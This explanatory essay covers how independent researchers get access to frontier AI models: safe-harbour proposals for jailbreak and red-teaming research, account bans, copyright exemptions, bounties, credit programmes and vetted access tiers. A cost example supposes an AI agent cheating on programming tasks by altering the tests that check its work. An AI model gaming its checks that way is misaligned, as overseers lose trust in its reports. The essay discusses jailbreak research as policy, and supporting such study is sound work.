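The paper describes two ways to do this. In one, the company lets universities, non-profits or public bodies decide which researchers get access. Each partner would have its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The authors suggest starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US public programme through which developers already give researchers credits. They note that Meta had used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But a company could still choose only a few partners, or leave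 out the more critical ones.

The other way is to offer a fair appeal. Suppose the doctoral student who wants to measure how often a model helps with hacking registers her study in advance. She gives her API key, university, research goals, timeline and the forbidden topics she plans to test. When the company's filters flag her account, staff look up her registration and check that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her violations match the plan and that she hasn't broken the disclosure rules. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account, but they must explain why to her university or supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

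This would work well for the student, but it probably wouldn't have saved Southen. He was an artist without a university's backing, and he found the problem while trying out a new product, before he could have registered a study. He also published his first results almost immediately instead of waiting 90 days. Longpre and colleagues want acceptable institutions to include non-profit groups with a record of trusted research, which would help some people outside universities. Their sketch would still shift some of the unfairness from people without friends at the company to people without an institution.

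### Abusers who pose as researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on a person's conduct. Anyone claiming it would have to obey the law and the disclosure rules, and be able to justify their actions in court afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to run a fraud would not meet these conditions, and the company could still sue them.

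"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also argues that the current system deters the wrong people. Its summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that honest researchers avoid investigating the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. The risk of losing an account may deter a researcher who needs it for years of other work more than it deters a criminal.

Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits, which follow the research anyway, but less well for account bans, because an appeal decided a month later can't take back working attack code that a user already has. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies may have to review some exemptions in advance. Because the proposed commitment covers penalties against accounts, a company could also leave a registered researcher's account open while its filters continued to block the most dangerous answers.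 The researcher would then learn how well the filters worked but not what the model would have produced without them. Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs a fuller discussion of counterarguments and more data on the trade-offs.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

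The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, asked for a broader exemption covering research into AI "trustworthiness". So did a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe harbour paper. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Groups representing app developers, copyright owners and the licensing bodies for disc encryption opposed the exemption, saying it was too broad and that contracts, not technical locks, were holding researchers back.

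The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but concluded that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own services. In its view, researchers don't bypass a digital lock when they open a new account after a ban, slow down to stay within a rate limit, or write a jailbreak prompt, which the model processes like any other prompt. The Office also worried that an exemption might imply that ordinary testing was illegal without one.

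The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office must consult, supported an exemption. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would fall under section 1201.

The Office accepted the Midjourney bans as some evidence that account requirements harm research, but noted that Southen had finished his project on new accounts and that there was no evidence that Midjourney had invoked section 1201 against him. It also found that Longpre and colleagues had given no specific example of research abandoned because of that law. Their other evidence of legal danger was also indirect. For instance, they pointed out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence.

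The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the refusal may let researchers who are threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak call the threat baseless. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had argued for the exemption on the Council's behalf. The article also warns that researchers still face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and when they break encryption for AI research that has no security purpose.

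After the decision, the promise not to ban researchers looks more important than the promise not to sue them, at least where copyright law is concerned. A lawyer for the opponents told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability." The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* set a deadline of August 24, 2026, for petitions for new exemptions in the next round, but even a successful petition would not oblige a company to reopen a researcher's account.

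### Bug bounties and the HackerOne framework

In July 2023, many leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that, by February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Three companies had policies that went beyond security research. Cohere allowed stress tests and attacks if researchers disclosed what they found. OpenAI's safe harbour covered "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety. Anthropic had started a bounty for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

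Bounties give researchers permission and sometimes money, but the company decides which flaws it wants reported. Someone who found a new universal jailbreak could earn a reward from Anthropic, but a student who carefully measured how often ordinary wordings get past the model's refusals would earn nothing, although the public might learn more about the product from her result.

Longpre and a larger group returned to the problem in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a way to share reports with every company affected. Sharing is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and rivals aren't alerted when one company pays a bounty.

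In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. It covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a shop that adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model can't give permission on that company's behalf.

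HackerOne's customers choose whether to adopt the framework. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted this safe harbour. The announcement also contains no promise to restore banned accounts and no role for independent reviewers, both of which were central to the second half of the 2024 proposal. Apart from the protections for outside evaluators in the European Union's code of practice, researchers still depend on what each company chooses to promise.

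Disputes about good faith may be hard to settle. Under *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's older framework for security research, organisations and researchers who disagree should look to common best practices in the field. Security researchers have had decades to develop these practices, but Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that AI researchers did not yet agree on whether to warn a company before publishing, or on how much of a working jailbreak to include.

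## Free credits and free seats for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic make few promises to protect researchers' accounts, but both give free API credits, usually up to $1,000, to people who study AI models. They give much larger sums to scientists who use the models for research in other fields, such as biology and mathematics.

### Two programmes for people who study AI

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on deploying AI responsibly, reducing its risks and understanding its effects on society. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for work on AI safety and alignment. The table compares the two programs' conditions.

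| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual award | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, with more in rare cases |
| Who may apply | People at a university or other research organisation, and non-profits that do research | Safety and alignment researchers, with no stated need for an affiliation |
| Countries | Those where OpenAI offers its API | Those where Anthropic offers Claude |
| Models | Any public model | Standard public models |
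| Reviews | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Reply to rejected applicants | An email after the review | None |
| Life of the credits | 12 months, with no extension | Not stated |
| Usage policy | Applies in full | Applies in full |

Both programmes differ from the general terms mainly in price. The doctoral student who wants to measure how often models help with hacking could run her $800 study for free under either one. But she would still see only what ordinary customers see, face the same filters and risk the same suspension. Winning credits doesn't help her qualify for Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators of its staff. Anthropic also reserves unreleased models for a very limited number of testing partners. Its credits don't cover fine-tuning, which it offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud.

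OpenAI's credits don't raise rate limits. A student on the free tier has to register a payment card, with a temporary $5 hold, before requesting higher limits. OpenAI also ties the credits to the account and institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another institution has to apply again. Neither company lists prior approval of findings as a condition, although OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first.

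Free credits can take months to arrive. A student who just misses OpenAI's March review waits until June, and then another four to six weeks for the credits. By then the company may have released a newer model. Anthropic is quicker because it reviews applications monthly. At both companies, applicants who can afford credits can buy them while they wait.

OpenAI has published two lists of topics. The one on its grants site includes interpretability, with a question about how models work "mechanistically". OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, apparently the later version, leaves interpretability out and adds the economic effects of AI and the ways people work with it. Interpretability was an odd fit because API credits don't let anyone look inside a model. Both lists include questions about how people could misuse the API and what kinds of "red teaming", or deliberate attacks on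 a system to find its flaws, would help. OpenAI therefore invites proposals for a kind of research that could get the researcher's account suspended. An applicant with such a proposal would do well to ask for written permission as well as credits, though the programme doesn't oblige OpenAI to give that permission.

### Who chooses, and what the companies disclose

Each company chooses the recipients itself. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its research priorities and whether the applicant and institution are real. Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions. It receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a week, so individual replies would take a lot of staff time. But sending an automatic one-line rejection would take almost no effort, and applicants would then know to look for money elsewhere.

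Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many awards it makes or who gets them, and OpenAI doesn't publish the number of applications either. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an acceptance rate or check the suspicion that contacts at a company help applicants get in. If Anthropic received 2,000 applications a month, it would be giving away credits with a list price of $24 million a year if it accepted them all, or $240,000 if it accepted one in a hundred.

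In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100. One of the 100 points was for disclosing where outsiders can apply for free credits, how the company selects people, and when applicants will get a decision. Anthropic and Google got the point. OpenAI didn't, because the assessors found no selection criteria or time frame for decisions, according to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

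These scores look questionable a year later. OpenAI now states its criteria and emails every applicant, while Anthropic, which received the point, does not notify applicants it rejects. The point was also awarded for disclosure rather than generosity, so a company could have earned it by announcing that it gives researchers no credits.

Companies could earn another point by disclosing special access, such as early or deeper access to a model, with statistics on how many users had it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored zero because they didn't give full statistics. Stanford CRFM records Anthropic's objection that the number of early-access customers doesn't clearly show how responsibly the company is behaving. The number alone doesn't, but a breakdown by type of organisation, which the assessors asked for, would show whether academics and non-profits get any special access.

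Google's Gemini Academic Program offers academic staff and doctoral students free credits and higher rate limits. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes Google's list of preferred topics, which includes evaluations and benchmarks as well as scientific discovery and robotics. Google reviews applications monthly and can remove access and credits at its discretion. A researcher halfway through a critical study might worry about losing access, even if Google never uses this power.

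Neither Meta nor xAI runs any of the 15 schemes listed in *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of free AI access for academics. That list also omits the Gemini Academic Program, so Meta or xAI could have a scheme that it missed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assessed Meta on Llama 4, an open-weight model that researchers can study without credits from Meta. xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest total in the Index, 14 out of 100.

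### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a research group wants to know how often an AI agent cheats on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that check its work. An agent works in steps, writing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The group writes 50 tasks and has the agent try each one five times, for a total of 250 runs.

The cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes. This estimate assumes that each run starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and takes 40 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and its tools return another 1,500. All of this text stays in the conversation, which the model rereads in full at every step. Developers charge much less for text that their servers have recently stored, or cached, and the estimate also assumes that the group's software uses the cache perfectly.

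Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 for input that it stores for later, $50 for output and $1 for cached input. The table excludes any extra amount Anthropic charges for storing text.

| | Tokens per run | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model writes | 20,000 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
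| Text it reads for the first time | 80,000 | $0.64 | $1.00 |
| Text it reads again | 1,560,000 | $0.31 | $1.56 |
| One run | | $1.75 | $3.56 |
| All 250 runs | | $438 | $890 |

A $1,000 award would cover the study on either model but not on both. It would leave little money for trial runs on Astra, or for repeating the study with a change, such as telling the agent that someone is watching. If the software didn't use the cache at all, the Fable study alone would cost $3,480. The group would also have to pay for the computers the agent works on and for the time needed to write 50 tasks.

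If the agent cheated in 4% of runs, the group would see about ten cases, enough to show that the problem exists and to study how it happens. But the group would struggle to show that a second model cheated more, even if it cheated twice as often.

Longer tasks cost far more because the model has more text to reread at every step. At 200 steps, a Fable run would cost about $15 and the full study about $3,790, assuming Anthropic charges the same rates for long conversations. The $1,000 would buy 65 runs, enough to try each task once with a few left over. On Astra it would buy about 20 runs, or fewer if the conversations were long enough to trigger OpenAI's higher rates. An award of this size therefore suits studies of short tasks much better than studies of long projects, where an agent has more time to go wrong unnoticed.

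The group could save money by using GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that costs a fifth as much as Astra. The original study would then cost $178, but the results wouldn't show how often Astra cheats. For several of its models, OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. These discounts work well for 10,000 separate questions, but an agent that waited two hours at each of 40 steps would need more than three days to finish one run.

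### Larger schemes for scientists

In July 2026 OpenAI started giving free accounts to scientists, mathematicians and engineers. The company promised access for 10,000 people that summer and for 100,000 through 2027 in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Each account is worth about as much as a year of OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list price, that is $2,400 per person and $240 million for all 100,000, although providing the accounts will cost OpenAI less.

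OpenAI wrote that the benefits of AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and "well-resourced labs." Yet applicants must work at selected universities that grant degrees and do a lot of research. A physicist at a small teaching college, who probably has less money for software, doesn't qualify. Approved researchers can each invite four collaborators from their institution. These collaborators count towards the total of 100,000 accounts, so the accounts could go to as few as 20,000 research groups.

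In August 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 seats for scientists. A standard seat is free for a year, and a premium seat with five times the usage costs $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) sets the terms. The head of a research group at an accredited university or non-profit institute applies and can then add members, up to 25 seats in all. Anthropic decides who is eligible "in its sole discretion" and may withdraw the discount from a group that doesn't use Claude for 90 days. Requests that Anthropic's service declines to process don't count as use. The plan is meant for groups whose universities have no agreement with the company, so it should reach some places that OpenAI's scheme leaves out. For a ten-person group, the plan cuts the yearly bill from about $2,400 to nothing, according to the University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*.

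Neither scheme is aimed at people who study AI. Axios notes that OpenAI's scheme doesn't meet their central request for models' weights and training data. A seat also gives access mainly to a company's apps, which are poorly suited to sending 10,000 test questions. Both the credits and the seats lower the price of access but leave the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Claude Fable still blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists have to use the company's Opus models unless they get into a separate programme for life scientists.

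However, the scientists' plan may now be a better deal for some safety researchers than the programme meant for them. In October 2026 Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Team plans. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists them as $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 a month per group. Computer science is an eligible field, so a computer science group with 25 free seats could get up to $6,000 in credits over a year, and one with five premium seats could get the same for $900. Even five free seats would bring $1,200, more than the usual safety award. The group's application would have to succeed and the usage policy would still apply, but the published conditions don't exclude groups that study Claude itself.

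Anthropic also gives larger grants through its AI for Science programme, which offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Earlier in 2026 the limit was $20,000 over six months. Anthropic judges applications on their scientific merit, likely impact and feasibility, and screens them for biological risks. The programme has supported hundreds of projects.

### Why more money goes to use than to scrutiny

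The largest AI for Science grant is 50 times the usual award for safety research. OpenAI has a similar gap. Its fund for open-source projects that use Codex, its coding tool, offered up to $25,000 in credits per project, and in September 2026 the company offered $1 billion in credits to people who defend computer networks (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*).

Developers have good reasons to spend heavily on helping researchers use their models. A model does obvious good when it helps find a treatment for a rare disease or helps a hospital fix a security flaw in its network. Scientists who rely on a model every day also notice its mistakes, so their use brings some scrutiny. And there are many more biologists and chemists than AI safety researchers.

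The difference in numbers explains why the total for science is larger, but not why each award is larger. Because there are fewer safety researchers, a company could more easily afford to give each of them $20,000. A likelier explanation is that gifts to users are partly marketing. A chemistry group that has spent a year building its work around Claude may well start paying when its free seats run out, and Anthropic's terms renew them at the current price unless the group cancels. A safety researcher is a less promising customer and may publish something embarrassing. This pattern could arise without either company intending to harm its critics.

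Some awards for safety work are larger. Thinking Machines Lab, which makes open-weight models and sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training and how much risk an open model could pose after release. The company had recently released open models of its own, so it may be funding research that makes them look bad. Grants like this both promote Tinker and fund scrutiny.

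OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The company promised fellows a monthly stipend, API credits and mentors from its staff, but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). The stipend can help cover living costs, which API credits can't. But fellows need references to get in and work closely with OpenAI staff, so the fellowship is less suited to the company's harshest critics.

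The companies also spend staff time on the evaluators they invite to test models before release. They don't publish what all this costs, so outsiders can't compare their total spending on use and on scrutiny. But the companies invite few evaluators, and the credit programmes are the main source of help for researchers they don't already know. With $1,000 in credits each, these researchers can run small studies but have to pay for larger ones themselves. This weakens outside scrutiny most where testing is expensive, and it gives an advantage to groups with other funders. Raising the limit to, say, $10,000 for a small number of good proposals would help without requiring either company to reveal anything new about its models.

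### From an award to a working account

A researcher who wins credits or a seat may still need permission from their own university. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, studied this step in September 2026. Ten of the 15 schemes on the original list qualified for the study. Of the other five, three had passed their deadlines and two offered general cloud computing without mentioning AI. AI companies ran six of the ten that qualified, including both of the credit programmes for people who study AI. A public agency ran one, and universities or groups of institutions ran three.

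Lavinda saved each scheme's public documents on the same day and analysed them in two separate passes with the help of AI models. Both passes used the same ten questions, and the answers from one were not available during the other. The table gives the main results.

| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accepts only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
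| Doesn't say how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Doesn't say who is liable for use of the account | 5 | 7 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't show a clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda expected the schemes to contain many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, such as an official's signature, but both passes found only three across all ten schemes. Most schemes explained who could get access, but many didn't describe what would happen next. "Authorization gap" is Lavinda's term for the difference between getting access and having permission to use it for the planned research.

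Some of these counts are more reliable than others. Lavinda measured agreement between the two passes with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was 1 for how long access lasts and for limits on the type of institution, but 0.36 for liability and 0.28 for the path from award to use. One pass counted 54 eligibility conditions and the other 37, partly because an application form can count as one condition or several. The 8 or 9 schemes without a clear path from award to use include unclear cases, so they are not all schemes where someone hit an obstacle. AI models helped with both passes, so the two could share mistakes, and even perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be between two people working alone.

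The second half of the study follows Lavinda's own award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at an unnamed American university. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with published papers and other unrestricted information, and what approval that would need. The system created a ticket automatically, but nobody had given a substantive answer eighteen days later, or by the time the paper came out.

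A wait of 18 days is not very long for a university office, and the date of the request comes from Lavinda's account. As Lavinda acknowledges, the case shows that such a delay can happen but not how often, and the university never refused permission. Most of the ten schemes are American, and companies' practices may differ from their public terms. Lavinda also holds an award from one of the schemes, apparently Anthropic's scientists' plan, since the paper cites its terms when describing the case. Lavinda says the provider had no part in the research. A recipient might still be inclined to blame the university more than the company, although the paper holds both responsible.

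Even with these limits, the case suggests that the same award can be worth more to some researchers than to others. A researcher can start at once if the university's lawyers and security staff have already approved the company's tools. Elsewhere, the first person to win an award may have to find out who can approve it, while the free year runs down. Under Anthropic's 90-day rule, a group that waits for its university's permission could also lose its free seats for not using them.

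Lavinda proposes that schemes report how many awards people use, how long they take to start, whether their institutions have approved the work and whether they are still using the access after, for example, 90 days. Universities could publish who decides on outside awards and how soon to expect an answer. The companies behind the two credit programmes would first have to publish how many awards they make.

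## Models released only to approved organisations

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved some of their most capable models, or versions with fewer safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

### Who received Mythos first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a first version, Mythos Preview, to members of Project Glasswing, its scheme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain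 critical software got access.

Anthropic picked the partners itself, mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements.

Later that month Anthropic released the next version under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to Glasswing partners. Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one, and Anthropic took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government allowed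 Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. In September Anthropic at first opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

By November, people could apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all customers and Mythos 5.2 to security professionals and life scientists who pass its checks. Both models cost the same, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so price now limits access to Mythos much less than approval does.

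### What approval lets a researcher test

Separate AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, screen customers' requests to Fable. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic notes that API customers have to set up this fallback themselves.

If the doctoral student measuring how much AI models help with hacking ran her test on Fable, many of her requests would be answered by Opus or not at all. She would learn about the filters and an older model, but little about Fable's own ability. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 with the fallback switched off, the model made no progress on them. The filters have since become more precise. Fable has been able to look for flaws in software since September, but Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits (code that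 uses a flaw to break in) or to do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

The filters also limit which of Anthropic's claims outsiders can check. Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, so an ordinary customer could come close to reproducing the Mythos result with Fable. For two hacking tests and one protein design test, the page gives only Mythos's scores: 76.3% on attack scenarios, 89.6% on rediscovering known flaws and 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. Researchers without approval can't check these scores. The 76.3% isn't comparable with the 61% listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, because each developer used its own tasks.

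Approved organisations still only send requests and read answers. They can't see the weights, so they lack the deeper access that Casper and colleagues want for audits. Anthropic also lifts safeguards only in an organisation's own field, so the biology filters still apply to a security team.

### How to get into the cybersecurity programme

Security professionals apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which also relaxes the safeguards on newer Opus and Sonnet models. Until October 2026, the program had one level of access and didn't include Mythos. The table shows the three current tiers, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

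| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit; individuals get access only for themselves | 75 | 25 |
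| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for much more at the Red Team level, including devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff.

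A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. In-house teams need evidence of their employer's security programme, such as a security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Applicants for the Specialized tier must show they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do at the tier below. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

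Applicants who don't get a higher tier still get a lower one if they qualify, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days. The rules don't specify how long approval lasts. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Members can also lose access for using the programme to serve clients without separate permission.

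The permission can be narrow. In September 2026, under the earlier single-level programme, Anthropic told one successful applicant that the relaxed safeguards covered only the uses described in its application. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) adds that the company could revoke or narrow the permission if the applicant went beyond those uses. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development and large-scale data theft.

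### Biology and OpenAI's schemes

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic set up the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Approval lasts 365 days for standard access and about 182 days for high-risk access, according to Lavinda. The fixed terms let Anthropic check members again, but a year-long high-risk project needs a renewal halfway through.

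Only organisations can join OpenAI's scheme for biology. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person to watch for it. Members must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and must pay certain costs if they breach the terms and someone else brings a claim as a result.

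A pharmaceutical company probably has all of this already, but in a three-person laboratory the only person available to manage insider threats may be the one most likely to use the model. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it alone judges this necessary to protect its services or business. It does not say how long approval lasts.

This scheme covers OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations that want its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an apparently older plan for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company, a harder condition for outsiders to meet than filling in a form.

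OpenAI has a cybersecurity scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The blogger George Liu enrolled in it and later applied to Anthropic's programme. He calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI also has Daybreak, a consortium of organisations that use its cybersecurity model, much like Project Glasswing.

### The US government's trusted partner list

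Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets new models early. That month President Trump signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

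The government then became much more involved. The administration acted against Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI opened only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the "long-term default."

CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) also reports a White House official's reply that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since officials could choose a model's customers without approving its release. OpenAI's statement about Sol is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources, because OpenAI had accepted the arrangement.

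By September companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that gives members the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported high demand for membership but confusion about it outside the administration.

The list's legal basis is unclear. A voluntary order can't compel a company to turn customers away. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, mainly keep technology from foreigners, and it isn't obvious that they would let officials approve one American hospital and refuse another. The list may depend on the companies' cooperation, which they have good reason to give after seeing Anthropic's models go offline.

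It is also unclear who runs the access list. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, links the government's new role to a programme called Gold Eagle. But Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as an effort to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and the people who do that work wouldn't necessarily choose who is on the list.

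The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps large companies, because they saw the rules in a preview that largely excluded open-source developers. Secrecy is also a problem for firms that want to join the government's partner list. A small security firm that Anthropic rejects can read the requirements, gather better evidence and reapply a week later, but it can't prepare this way for the government's list.

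### The case for vetting

Security teams and criminals need many of the same skills. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's records system, the hospital can fix it or a gang can use it to steal the records. Biology has similar cases. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill could help researchers develop treatments or help someone else design a dangerous virus.

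Limiting access at first gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. By then, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, written on the day of the launch.

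The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the model was dangerous, but weaker evidence that the head start worked. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a company has found but not fixed, and Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws. Measuring how much the early access helped would require a count of the fixes partners made before similar models spread. The head start becomes a weaker reason for restricting Mythos as rivals catch up, though the risk of misuse remains.

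Vetting also makes monitoring more useful, because the developer knows who is behind each account. For biological AI, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes checking a researcher's identity and institution, screening what the model produces, and watching for patterns of use that don't fit the stated research. Monitoring could catch a scientist who passes the identity checks but slowly drifts into misuse. Banks combine similar checks to catch money laundering. Anthropic similarly verifies members of its cybersecurity programme and by default keeps Mythos requests for 30 days.

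### Who gets left out

Critics can point out that ten of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were large companies. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing and other participants in the preview. Divided equally among the first 200 or so partners, the full amount would be about $500,000 each, or 500 times the usual award for a safety researcher. But Anthropic was choosing organisations whose software millions of people use, and most of those are large. A non-profit could qualify on the same grounds, as the Linux Foundation did.

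The criticism was stronger in April than it is now. Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters can all apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Small testing firms can apply for the Red Team tier. Independent researchers who want to write exploits still can't qualify alone, however skilled, because the Red Team tier is only for organisations. This rule makes some sense, since an organisation can supervise its staff and control their devices, but it excludes people who have found serious flaws while working independently.

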